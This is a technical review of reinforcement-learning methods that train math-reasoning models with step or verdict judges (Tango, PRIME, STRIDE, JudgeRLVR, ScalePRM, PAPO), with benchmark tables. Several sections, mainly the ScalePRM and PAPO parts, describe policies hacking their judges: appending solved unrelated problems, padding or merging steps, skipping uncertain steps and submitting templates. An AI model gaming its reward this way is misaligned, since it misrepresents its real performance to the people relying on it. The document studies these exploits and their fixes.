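| Test | Qwen, GRPO | Qwen, Tango | Llama, GRPO | Llama, Tango |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.6 | 81.4 | 66.8 | 69.2 |
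| OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 43.9 | 34.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 47.5 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Average of the five | 37.0 | 46.1 | 32.3 | 33.5 |
| Average of four non-mathematics tests | 57.6 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 52.3 |

The nine-point gain for Qwen is large, and Tango gave similar gains with two other reinforcement learning methods in place of GRPO. The competition scores inflate that gain somewhat. Each AIME has thirty problems, so doubling the 2025 score meant solving three more. But the policy also gained about seven points on both MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, which have many more problems.

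On MATH-500, Tango matched GRPO's 200-update result after 60 policy updates. That count excludes the judge's updates and the time the judge spends writing verdicts. The judge had received about 60 updates by then, including those from when it trained alone. Zhang and colleagues report that the full 200-update run took 40 hours on eight H20 processors, compared with 32 for GRPO. When GRPO also ran for 40 hours, it scored 74.4 with more updates and 75.2 with larger batches, so extra computing power does not explain Tango's 81.4.

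The Llama results are much weaker. Tango raised the mathematics average by 1.2 points, less than the spread of about two points between repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned Tango less carefully than its inventors. Still, this is the only test here of Tango on a second model family, and it gives little reason to expect a nine-point gain elsewhere.

Zha and colleagues tested whether both models need to keep learning, using a toy task in which the policy takes the last letter of each word in a list and joins the letters together. A program can check every step. Both the policy and the judge were Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training both models worked best. The judge soon stopped improving when the policy was frozen, and a policy trained with a frozen judge made no progress for 20 updates and finished below one trained with plain GRPO.

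The frozen judge in that experiment was poor from the start, because it had only been fine-tuned briefly to learn the format. The result shows that a poor judge can do harm even at a low weight, but not that a good judge becomes poor if it stops learning. Cui and colleagues' experiment tests the second claim more directly.

### Can the judge drift into agreement with the policy?

A judge that approved everything would lose reward on every wrong solution, so the answer check limits how inaccurate its final verdicts can become. It doesn't limit errors in the step labels. A judge could give every step the same label, or label the steps almost at random, and still earn full reward if its final verdict was correct. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains judges of images, warns that a judge rewarded only for its verdict can earn that reward by guessing or following surface patterns. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct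 may have learned such a shortcut in the TIPS experiments.

Tango's judge learned something about assessing steps. It scored 11 points higher on ProcessBench than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct given only a prompt, and its step labels in the last-letter task became more accurate throughout training. However, the ProcessBench solutions come from other models, so the benchmark can't show whether the judge has become too lenient towards the kinds of steps its own policy tends to write. The mathematics training data couldn't be used to check this either, because it had no step labels.

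Two examples in the paper's appendix show that the parts of a judgment can be inconsistent with each other. In one, the policy gives "d" as the last letter of both "overflown" and "forgotten". The judge correctly rejects both steps, then declares the whole solution correct.

In the other example, the problem is to count the integers n for which a certain square root is real. One step covers the case where log n is between 0 and 1. A fraction there has a positive numerator and a negative denominator, but the step concludes that the fraction is positive. The judge rejects the step, but the reason it gives is that no integer n lies between 0 and 1. This confuses n with log n and misses the sign error. A reward based on labels would count this label as correct, but the judge would probably make the same mistake on a sound step.

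The best evidence against drift comes from STRIDE, which trains its judge in nearly the same way. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the judge's criticism during training. The judge's accuracy at locating errors rose from 0.08 to 0.68, and the helpfulness of its criticism rose from 0.12 to 0.75. But STRIDE's policy gets no reward from the step labels, so training doesn't push it to write steps that the judge overrates. Tango's training does create that pressure, and no comparable measurement exists for Tango.

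Zha and colleagues also argue that a judge that samples its written verdicts is harder to exploit than one that returns a fixed score. They did not test this separately. Sampling makes each verdict less predictable, but if the judge approves an empty phrase nine times in ten, it still earns a high reward on average.

The shrinking α probably protects the policy more. If it decays evenly over 200 updates, it is about 0.025 by update 60 and 0.01 by update 100, so exploiting the judge late in training would gain the policy very little. The decay also limits what the experiment can show about updating the judge, because the judge has hardly any influence by the time a fixed one would be most out of date.

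Keeping the two models separate also helps. *$V_1$* (2026) trains a single model both to solve problems and to compare solutions. The paper explains that if the comparisons include pairs of wrong solutions, the model can learn to write empty solutions because they are easy to judge correctly. Tango avoids this incentive because its policy receives no reward for the judge's success. In Chen and Pan's work, the generator and judge shared trainable weights, so updates to the generator also changed the judge. This alone lowered the judge's score for ranking a fixed set of good and bad images from 0.81 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

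The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that training a judge alongside the policy helps the judge adapt as the policy's outputs change, but that without an outside reference, both can settle on the same shortcuts. Tango has such a reference for every final answer but not for the individual steps.

### PRIME: token rewards without written verdicts

The method of Cui and colleagues, PRIME, came a few months before Tango and keeps its judge current at lower cost. The judge is a copy of the policy's starting model and writes no verdicts. Its reward for a token is

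r = β · log(judge's probability of the token / reference model's probability of the token)

The reference model is the same starting model with its weights frozen, and β is 0.05. The judge and the reference are identical at the start, so every token's reward is zero. The sum of the token rewards over a solution serves as a prediction of whether the answer is right, and the judge trains on the results of the answer check. If correct solutions tend to contain a certain token in a certain context, the judge learns to give that token a higher probability than the reference does, and the token gets a positive reward.

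Because the judge needs only outcome labels, it can learn from each batch of solutions before scoring them for the policy. Cui and colleagues add the judge's token rewards to the outcome reward and compare each rollout's rewards with the average for the other rollouts in its group.

After 240 updates, PRIME averaged 41.0 over seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for the same method with only outcome rewards. PRIME needed 40% as many updates to reach the outcome-only baseline's training reward. Each update took 680 seconds instead of 531, so PRIME reached that reward in about half the time. It also stayed ahead in a longer run of 800 updates.

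Cui and colleagues also trained a judge in advance on 500,000 extra solutions from other models. Updating that judge during the policy's training worked better than freezing it. Both runs began with the same judge, so this is good evidence for keeping a judge current. Surprisingly, the judge that began as a copy of the starting model, without the advance training, did better still. Cui and colleagues suspect it did better because it learned only from the policy's own solutions.

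PRIME's accuracy measurements cover whole solutions, so they don't show that its token rewards fall on the right tokens. A person can't easily check this either, because PRIME gives no written reasons for its rewards. In the RL Tango experiments, PRIME averaged 44.8 on the five mathematics benchmarks and Tango 49.5 after 300 updates, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to Tango's written verdicts alone.

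### STRIDE: criticism that restarts a failed solution

STRIDE also trains a judge alongside the policy and rewards the judge for its verdict on the final answer. The policy then receives the judge's criticism as text, but its reward depends only on the answer check.

In each cycle, the policy gets nine ordinary GRPO updates, the judge gets three, and the policy then gets one more update on restarted solutions. For the restarts, STRIDE picks problems on which every attempt failed and the judge recognised the failure. It finds the first step the judge rejected and has the policy continue from that point, with the judge's criticism in its prompt. It also restarts from each earlier step, in case one of those caused the error.

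In one example, the policy has to solve 2^(2x) − 5·2^x + 4 = 0. It substitutes u = 2^x, then wrongly factors the result as (u − 4)(u + 1). The judge corrects the second factor to (u − 1), and the policy then reaches the right answers, x = 0 and x = 2.

STRIDE averaged 51.1 on the five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen, five points above Tango, and 36.0 with Llama, 2.5 points above it. Zhang and colleagues tested its parts on MATH-500 with Qwen:

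| Restart points | Criticism in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | No | 74.6 |
| First rejected step | No | 74.8 |
| First rejected step | Yes | 78.5 |
| Every step up to it | No | 79.1 |
| Every step up to it | Yes | 84.6 |
| Every step up to it, with step rewards added | Yes | 82.6 |

Restarting from several places without any criticism raised the score by 4.5 points, so the criticism accounts for only part of the gain. Adding step rewards lowered the score by two points. The quality of the judge also mattered a lot. With an untrained judge, the full method scored 75.2, barely above GRPO and below the version without criticism.

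This design does not reward the policy for satisfying the judge. Bad criticism could still harm the policy, because some restarts may succeed in spite of it, and the update will reinforce them along with whatever they took from the criticism. Zhang and colleagues say that it cannot do harm because the restarts' advantages are zero if they all fail, but that argument does not cover restarts that succeed. The policy also trains on prompts that contain a judge's comments, which it will not have when it solves problems alone. The scores suggest that what it learns still helps without the comments, but the restarts solved only 6.8% of the problems on which every ordinary attempt had failed.

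### JudgeRLVR: teaching the policy to judge first

Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, first train the policy itself to judge whole solutions, rewarding it when its verdict agrees with the answer check. They then train the same model to solve problems with outcome rewards only. Because this second stage uses no judge, it avoids the problem of an outdated one.

One experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger and more recent model than those in the other experiments. The model trained for 145 updates on judging solutions, then for 105 on solving problems, while the baseline trained for all 250 updates on solving. The judging examples came from both the model itself and a smaller Xiaomi model, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem.

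| Training | Mathematics average | Tokens per solution | Average on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 22,600 | 74.5 |
| Solving only | 76.1 | 23,400 | 73.7 |
| Judging only | 75.9 | 22,400 | 77.8 |
| Judging and solving mixed, then solving | 79.7 | 16,400 | 75.0 |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8 | 14,800 | 78.1 |

Training the model to judge before training it to solve raised the mathematics average by 3.7 points over outcome-only training. It also made the solutions much shorter, although nothing in the reward favoured short solutions. Words such as "but" and "wait" also became rarer during the solving stage. Duo and colleagues think the model had learned to reject bad approaches before writing them out, but this explanation remains a guess.

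Training only on judging improved mathematics almost as much as training only on solving. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports a similar result, along with better reasoning traces. The order of the stages barely affected mathematical accuracy, which was 79.7 when the two tasks were mixed in the first stage. The order mattered more on other tasks, such as coding and following instructions, where the mixed version scored three points lower.

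## ScalePRM: a step judge as the only reward, without reference answers

Tango, PRIME, STRIDE and JudgeRLVR all need training problems with known answers. *ScalePRM*, which Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues first posted in December 2025 and have since revised and renamed, describes a generative step judge that doesn't need known answers. The judge is trained on a larger model's majority votes, and its verdicts are the policy's only reward. The resulting policy scored higher than one trained by checking the final answer.

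### Labels from repeated checking

Rahman and colleagues took 8,000 mathematics problems and had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solve each eight times. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked each of the 64,000 solutions 16 times without seeing the correct answer. In each check, it analysed every step, labelled it correct or incorrect, and ended with a verdict on the whole solution. The majority label for each step became its final label. The researchers then randomly picked one of the checks that agreed with the majority on every step and used it as a training example.

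Suppose a solution has three steps. Of the 16 checks, 15 accept the first step, 5 accept the second and 3 accept the third. The majority labels are correct, incorrect, incorrect, and the judge learns from a check that gave exactly those labels. Labeling the training data this way takes about a million checks by a 32-billion-parameter model, but it is done only once. With StepWiser's method, a mistake can get a good label if the policy later recovers from it. That can't happen here, because the labels come from checking the step itself.

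To test the labels, the researchers annotated 788 steps in 75 solutions without seeing the model's labels. A single check agreed with them on 76% of the steps, and the majority of 16 checks agreed on 89%. If each check had been right 76% of the time and the mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Many of the remaining errors are therefore probably ones that the 32B model makes repeatedly. More votes would not remove these errors, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

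Rahman and colleagues also tried other ways of making labels. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each set of about 63,000 examples to make two judges per set. One judge writes its reasons before labelling each step, and the other gives only the labels and a final verdict. The table shows their scores on ProcessBench.

| How the 32B model made the labels | Judge with labels only | Judge with written reasons |
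|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, then criticised and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the final verdict, then criticised and revised | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Check with the correct answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on each step did slightly better than showing the model the correct answer. The researchers think seeing the answer biased the model toward approving flawed steps in solutions that ended on the right number and rejecting sound steps in solutions that ended on a wrong one. Showing the answer still helped overall, since labels made with it beat those from a single check without it by 2.5 and 3.4 points. The results show that voting can replace the answer, but not whether using both would work better, because no version combined the answer with 16 votes.

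The voting also worked without a larger model. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote the solutions, checked them and was then trained as the judge. It scored 65.1 with step votes and 61.8 with single checks, compared with 52.2 when only prompted. These scores are respectable for judges built on models that had not learned to reason at length, though GenPRM and TIPS scored higher with smaller models that had learned to do so.

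### Four rewards from the same verdicts

The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as in Tango, and it was similarly fine-tuned to mark its steps. It then trained with GRPO on 17,000 other problems, with 16 rollouts for each. The judge read each complete solution, labelled its n steps and gave a final verdict y, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A simple program also computed a format score F, which is 1 if the solution has exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result and nothing after the answer, and 0 otherwise.

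The researchers turned the judge's output into training signals in four ways:

- Final verdict: r = F · y
- Share of correct steps: r = F · (0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y), where k is the number of steps labelled correct
- Selective advantage: each step receives the advantage A from the final verdict if A ≥ 0 and the step is correct, or if A < 0 and the step is incorrect. Otherwise it receives 0.
- Tango's mixture: A = 0.8 · A_verdict + 0.2 · A_steps

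The first two give every token in a solution the same advantage. Selective advantage is essentially the rule that worked best in FaithRL, where the labels came from listed evidence. The last replaces Tango's answer check with the judge's verdict and keeps the step weight at 0.2 instead of shrinking it.

Suppose a group has two solutions of four steps each. The judge approves the first solution and all of its steps. It rejects the second, labelling its first two steps correct and its last two incorrect. The table shows each step's advantage and each method's average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

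| Method | Approved solution | Rejected solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 41.1 |
| Share of correct steps | +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | lowest of the four |
| Selective advantage | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0, 0, −1, −1 | 44.0 |
| Tango's mixture | +1.26, +1.15, +1.03, +0.92 | −1.26, −1.38, −1.49, −1.15 | 41.2 |

The first two methods differ only in larger groups, where solutions with the same verdict can have different proportions of correct steps. Selective advantage does not penalise the correct steps of the failed solution. Tango's mixture penalises the first correct step more than the last wrong one, because each step's advantage includes the scores of the steps after it.

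Averaging step scores into the reward has done badly elsewhere too. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen3 policies on a mix of the answer reward and a classifier judge's average step score. All three scored 1.4 to 3.1 points lower than with plain GRPO.

Selective advantage scores highest in this comparison, but the ranking of the top three methods is uncertain because the accuracies don't match the main results in *ScalePRM*. There, the policy trained on the final verdict scores 85.4, 30.0 and 20.0 on the same three tests, an average of 45.1 instead of 41.1. This four-point discrepancy is larger than selective advantage's lead, and the main results don't include selective advantage. The two sets of figures may come from different checkpoints.

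### How much better than the answer check?

All the main results use the final verdict as the reward. The policy gives one answer to each problem, except in the last row, which averages over 16 sampled answers.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Answer check | Judge with labels only | Judge with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.0 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 30.0 |
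| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 66.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 34.7 | 40.0 | 38.7 | 42.7 |
| MinervaMath | 34.2 | 37.5 | 37.1 | 40.1 |
| Average | 34.5 | 43.9 | 44.1 | 47.4 |
| Average, 16 sampled answers | 34.6 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 45.2 |

The judge with written reasons beat the answer check by 3.5 points. About two thirds of that lead comes from AMC and the two AIMEs, and the lead on each AIME is one problem. On the three larger tests, the lead is 1.7 to 2.7 points. The lead also remains over 16 sampled answers, so it is not just due to chance in sampling a single answer. It could still be due to chance in the training run, because the table doesn't include the spread over repeated runs.

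On the five tests that Zha and colleagues used for Tango, this policy averages 48.9, close to Tango's 49.5. Its training used no reference answers and kept the judge fixed, though the judge was twice as large as Tango's.

Each solution received a single yes-or-no reward, as it would from an answer check. Every step of a solution got the same advantage, so better credit assignment cannot explain the gain. A judge can hardly be more reliable than a comparison with the known answer at determining whether the final answer is right, so it is unclear why training with the judge produced a better policy.

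One possibility is that the judge rejected right answers with bad working. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to check rollouts with correct answers from three models, and it found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the policy in *ScalePRM*, with an answer check as the reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its correct answers still came from flawed reasoning throughout training. When they treated these solutions as failures, the policy improved more slowly at first but ended with a clearly higher score on AIME 2024. A judge that reads the working can provide some of this benefit, and it can also distinguish between solutions in a group where every answer is right.

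Formatting could also explain some of the gain. The formula for the judge's reward includes the format check F, while the formula for the answer reward does not, so the model may have learned to present answers in a form that the tests accept. The judge might also accept correct answers that the answer check rejects over formatting. It would help to know how often the judge and the answer check disagreed during training, and in which direction, but Rahman and colleagues don't report this.

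ScalePRM compared three judges trained on the same kind of labels, each using only its final verdict to reward the policy. With a judge that output only a verdict, the policy's average accuracy on MATH-500 and the two AIMEs was 33.5%. Adding step labels to the judge's output raised this only to 34.0%, but also adding written reasons for those labels raised it to 41.1%. The answer check got 38%. No judge reasoned about the solution as a whole without dividing it into steps, so the experiment can't separate the value of checking step by step from the value of reasoning before the verdict.

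Some of the gain may also be knowledge transferred from larger models. The 32B model that made the labels has more than four times as many parameters as the policy, and the judge has twice as many as the policy. A useful comparison would be to have the 32B model solve each of the 17,000 training problems 16 times, then reward the policy for matching its most common answer. This also needs no known answers, and it would probably take less compute than running a judge throughout training. If this worked as well, the case for judging the steps would be much weaker. The larger models presumably also learned mathematics partly from problems with known answers, so training with the judge still benefits from existing answers, although it needs no new ones.

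The researchers tested votes by the policy itself, rewarding each rollout for agreeing with the most common answer among the 16 in its group. Training tracked the answer check at first, then collapsed after 150 updates, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. With a reward based on its own confidence, the policy similarly became confidently wrong. In both cases, the policy could raise its reward by changing the votes or confidence used to calculate it. The policy cannot change votes that another model cast before training began.

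Random rewards brought no improvement over the starting policy, so the judge's verdicts must have carried real information. But the result may still depend on the choice of policy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a later study also led by Rahman, tested majority votes and self-confidence as rewards across model families and subjects. Under long training, only majority voting with mathematics-specialised Qwen models succeeded, and the other combinations ended in reward hacking. Neither reward uses a trained judge, but the result suggests that these Qwen models learn unusually well from imperfect rewards. The policy in *ScalePRM* is one of these models, and the method has not been shown to work with another family.

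### The lower-scoring judge trained the better policy

The judge with written reasons scored 1.8 points lower on ProcessBench than the judge with labels only, but the policy trained with it scored 3.3 points higher than the policy trained with the labels-only judge.

The two numbers measure different skills, because this reward depends only on the judge's final verdict. A judge that points to step 4 when the error is in step 3 fails the ProcessBench item but still gives the policy the right reward. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a broader benchmark for reward models, found that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, because the result also depends on the training setup.

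Larger differences between judges do seem to affect the policies trained with them. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to detect flawed solutions, and using it as the judge produced a better policy than using the same model without that training. A developer could reasonably use a benchmark to discard bad judges before the short training runs that Tiwari and colleagues recommend.

Written reasons did not make the judge safe, however. Without the format check, policies exploited both judges within 50 to 100 updates.

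### How policies exploited the generative judges

When the final verdict was the reward, the first exploit to appear was adding a solved problem. After a failed attempt, the policy added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the judge gave its verdict on that one. The reward climbed to 1.0 while accuracy on MATH-500 and both AIMEs dropped to nearly zero. Training with a judge that gave only a verdict lasted longer but collapsed suddenly at around update 400.

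In one example, the problem asks how many minutes Aya takes to walk 9 kilometres at a certain speed, including a stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer is 204 minutes. The policy gave an intermediate value, 2.5 kilometres per hour, as its final answer. It then multiplied the matrix (−1 10) by −½, got (½ −5), and repeated that exercise. The judge gave the response full reward.

The format check fixed this by giving zero reward to any response with a second boxed result or text after the answer. It also rules out the empty replies that classifier judges wrongly rewarded, since they contain no answer. The stable runs therefore relied partly on a fixed program, though that program did not use the correct answers. As with PURE's judge-only runs, detecting a collapse also required test problems with known answers.

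If the reward is based on the share of correct steps, the policy can raise it by splitting the work into trivial steps. A failed solution with two of its four steps marked correct earns 0.4 × 2/4 = 0.20. If the policy pads it to 20 steps and the judge still rejects only two, it earns 0.4 × 18/20 = 0.36, even though it contains the same two errors.

Padding can earn as large an advantage as a fully correct solution, even though the correct solution's reward is 1, because GRPO compares solutions only within a group. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem fail, and the eight padded solutions earn 0.36 while the other eight earn 0.20. The mean is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.08, so the padded solutions get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if half the group had been right. On problems the policy can't solve, padding may be the easiest thing for it to learn.

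The policy padded correct solutions too. At update 80, it took 19 steps to find the number bases in which 17 divides 97. At update 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer, and one of its early steps was "Similarly, 97_b is another number in base b." The longer solution also wrongly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before ruling it out. One bad step lowers the share of correct steps by under 3 percentage points in a 39-step solution, compared with more than 5 in a 19-step solution.

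Selective advantage had the same problem for a different reason. Suppose a failed solution has an advantage of −1 and the judge rejects two of its steps. If the solution has four steps, half of them are penalised, but if it has 20, only a tenth are. A successful solution keeps its positive advantage on nearly every step, however many it has. Padding a successful solution therefore brings no penalty, and padding a failed one leaves most of its steps unpenalised. The judge also became worse at finding errors as solutions grew longer.

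Rahman and colleagues mention step penalties as the remedy but give no formula. The 44.0 for selective advantage presumably comes from a run with such a penalty, so the score is hard to reproduce.

Two other projects describe their fixes in full. Liu and colleagues used a classifier judge to find the first error in a failed solution and rewarded the part before it. Their policy learned to break a long faulty step into many short ones, so that more of the text came before the error. To prevent this, the researchers stopped rewarding the end of the correct part, excluding as many tokens as the problem statement contained. The number of steps fell substantially, and the three policies averaged 1.4 to 1.9 points above plain GRPO. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, the policy wrote sentences that matched the source text but added no information. The fix compares each sentence with the most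 similar earlier one and penalises repetition. Using only one earlier sentence keeps the penalties from adding up in long solutions.

**Putting everything into one step.** With Tango's mixture, policies learned the opposite behaviour, writing their whole solution as one step. Each of a solution's K steps earns +1/K if judged correct and −1/K if judged incorrect, so a failed solution with two correct and two incorrect steps gets a total of zero. If the policy puts the same text inside a single pair of step tags, K is 1. The judge still tried to divide the text into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, and the solution earned +1. Step penalties are again the stated remedy.

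Tango's own policies could gain much less from this exploit because their step rewards had a smaller, shrinking weight. But the exploit also occurs with other judges. In *ExpRL* (2026), about 98% of a Qwen3-4B model's solutions contained at least one step marker before training on step-based rewards. Afterward, many had one step or none. A related model trained without a length limit kept a wide range of step counts, so the collapse depends on the model or the training setup as well as the reward.

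**Skipping the uncertain steps.** Ding and colleagues found another exploit when they rewarded the proportion of steps that came before the first error their generative judge detected. The policy wrote down only the steps it was very likely to get right and skipped the rest. Accuracy improved early on and then stalled. They switched to a simpler rule that gives 1 for a right answer with no detected flaw, 0 for a right answer with a detected flaw, and −1 for a wrong answer. Changing the number of steps then doesn't raise the reward, though hiding a flaw still could.

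A generative judge can also fill in what the policy left out. *Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a policy to propose research ideas, using a judge that compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The policy learned to submit templates such as "your answer here", and the judge filled in the missing idea, matched it to the abstract, and gave full reward. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, then rose to almost 1.0 by the eleventh. The researchers found the exploit by reading samples that had earned full reward, and fixed it by modifying the judge. The judge in *ScalePRM* assessed individual steps and had no reference to copy from, but a step judge that can solve the problem itself might make a similar mistake when a solution skips a step.

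## PAPO, VeriGate and SGPO: adding a judge to the answer check

The judge in *ScalePRM* worked without known answers, and the policies trained with it learned to exploit it. Most mathematics training sets include answers, so a developer can keep the answer check and add a judge, but combining the two scores is difficult.

The simplest method adds the judge's score and the answer check into one reward. *Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues) combines format, answer and classifier-judge rewards in a fixed ratio of 1:4:3. Its 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, improved from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024, a gain of between two and three problems.

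When all the rollouts in a group have the same outcome, GRPO's normalization cancels even a small weight on the judge's score, and the policy trains on the judge alone. Suppose the reward is the answer check plus 0.01 times the judge's score. Two rollouts both have wrong answers, and the judge scores them 0.9 and 0.1, so their rewards are 0.009 and 0.001. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.005, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.004. The advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one answer had been right. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), which sums the rewards in this way to train agents, counts this as a benefit because the judge can then distinguish between attempts with the same outcome. That is true if the judge is right.

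A weight applied after standardisation keeps its size, which is one reason to combine the signals as advantages instead of rewards. RL Tango and PAPO (Tan and colleagues) both do this.

### The two failures behind PAPO

PAPO's judge is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It receives the problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution, analyses the reasoning, and scores the solution as a whole rather than step by step. A score of 1 means every step is correct and clearly shown, 0.5 means the solution is generally correct but omits details or contains minor errors, and 0 means it has fatal errors or doesn't address the problem.

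Tan and colleagues first tried each signal alone on Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 problems and eight rollouts each. With only the answer check, accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 46.3% after 750 updates and fell to 43.0% by update 1,090. In this run, identical rewards eventually left 69% of the rollouts without a signal.

When the judge's score was the only reward, accuracy rose to 44.0% in the first 300 updates. Then the solutions became longer and accuracy declined. After update 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates, while the reward rose to its maximum.

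The exploit resembles the one in *ScalePRM*, where the policy appended a solved problem. One test problem was to find every positive integer n such that n² + 1 divides n! + 1, and the answer is 1. All three solutions sampled from the collapsed policy started sensibly, but after 1,500 to 2,000 tokens they switched to finding the t that makes the vectors (t, 1) and (1, −2) perpendicular, and gave 2 as the final answer. The policy collapsed even though the judge had a reference solution to compare with during training.

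Multiplying the two rewards avoids the collapse, because a wrong answer always earns 0. But the best accuracy was 46.7%, barely above the 46.3% from the answer check alone.

### How PAPO combines the scores

PAPO keeps the ordinary GRPO advantage from the answer check, A_out, and adds a separately standardised advantage from the judge's scores:

A_proc = (judge's score − mean over right answers) / standard deviation over right answers

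A = A_out + A_proc

The second term is zero for every wrong answer, and for a right answer that is the only right one in its group. Suppose three of four answers are right, and the judge scores the right ones 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The last column shows the advantages from multiplying the rewards instead.

| Answer | Judge's score | A_out | A_proc | PAPO | Multiplied rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.58 | +1.41 | +1.99 | +1.41 |
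| Right | 0.5 | +0.58 | −0.71 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Right | 0.5 | +0.58 | −0.71 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Wrong | not used | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.41 |

PAPO slightly discourages the two correct but untidy solutions. This is intentional, since the policy should prefer the tidy solution. *GDEPO* (2026) treats the same effect as a hazard of composite rewards in general, and proves that other reward components can give a correct answer a negative advantage.

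How much it discourages them depends on the rest of the group. If all eight answers are right and the judge gives seven of them 1 and the last one 0.5, the last one gets an advantage of −2.65. GRPO gives the same advantage to a single wrong answer among seven right ones. Standardisation removes the size of the difference, so losing half a mark for untidiness can lower an answer's advantage as much as being wrong.

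With eight rollouts, a right answer still always gets a higher advantage than a wrong answer in the same group, but in larger groups it may not. If twelve of sixteen answers are right and the judge marks down only one of the twelve, that answer gets −2.74, while each wrong answer gets −1.73. Anyone using PAPO with larger groups might want to cap the process term.

Tan and colleagues attribute multiplication's weak result to its single standardisation, in which the difference between right and wrong answers makes the judge's distinctions small by comparison. The example partly supports this, since multiplication separates tidy from untidy solutions by 1.41, compared with 2.12 for PAPO. But this can't be the whole explanation. When every answer in a group is right, the multiplied reward is the judge's score, and standardising it gives exactly PAPO's process advantage, so multiplication should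 restore the missing signal in these groups just as well. Halving the weight of PAPO's process term would also reduce its separation in the example to 1.06, below that of multiplication, yet PAPO with the halved weight still reached about 48%.

Another difference that may matter more is that multiplication makes a correct answer count as a failure whenever the judge scores it 0. The paper doesn't test this effect separately.

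### What PAPO gained

Tan and colleagues compared PAPO with outcome-only training on five models, using DAPO as the outcome-only method for Qwen3-4B and GRPO for the other four. The overall average covers four mathematics tests, a science test and a coding test.

| Model | OlympiadBench, answer check | OlympiadBench, PAPO | Overall, answer check | Overall, PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.3 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
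| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3 | 51.3 | 41.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 59.8 | 47.1 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.0 | 61.1 | 47.8 | 53.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.2 | 73.4 | 57.5 | 61.5 |

PAPO scored higher in 28 of 30 comparisons, each covering one model on one test. Both exceptions involved the smallest Qwen model. Each score is an average over three random seeds, and the standard deviation across seeds on OlympiadBench was at most 1.6 points. The evidence is therefore stronger than for StepWiser, Tango or *ScalePRM*, whose main gains lack a measure of variation. PAPO also improved OlympiadBench scores by 2.6 to 5.9 points when added to four other variants of GRPO.

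They varied parts of the design on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 46.3 |
| Multiplied rewards | 46.7 |
| PAPO with four rollouts per problem | about 47 |
| PAPO with half the process weight | about 48 |
| PAPO with process scores standardised over all answers | 49.6 |
| PAPO | 51.3 |
| PAPO with a 120-billion-parameter judge and five score levels | 54.7 |

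Small groups do worse partly because fewer of them contain two right answers to compare. The last row changes both the judge and the scale, so we can't tell from it which one helped. The larger judge ran on eight H200 processors and scored about 9.4 solutions per second. PAPO uses scores only for right solutions, which make up roughly 60% of each 1,024-solution batch late in training, so judging then takes a little over a minute per update.

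Any score that differs between right answers would keep training going, so the researchers also tried replacing the judge's scores with other numbers. With random scores, accuracy peaked at 42.4% and ended at 37.4%, below the 45.0% and 43.0% for the answer check alone in the matching run. Rewarding longer right answers raised the peak to 47.0%, but accuracy then fell to 40.5%. With the judge's scores, PAPO peaked at 50.0% and ended at 49.7%, so those scores must contain useful information beyond length.

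The length test also shows why PAPO excludes wrong answers. When the researchers rewarded length across the whole group, including wrong answers, final accuracy was 1.7%. The version that scored 49.6 in the table doesn't test this exclusion, because it gave every wrong answer a process score of 0.

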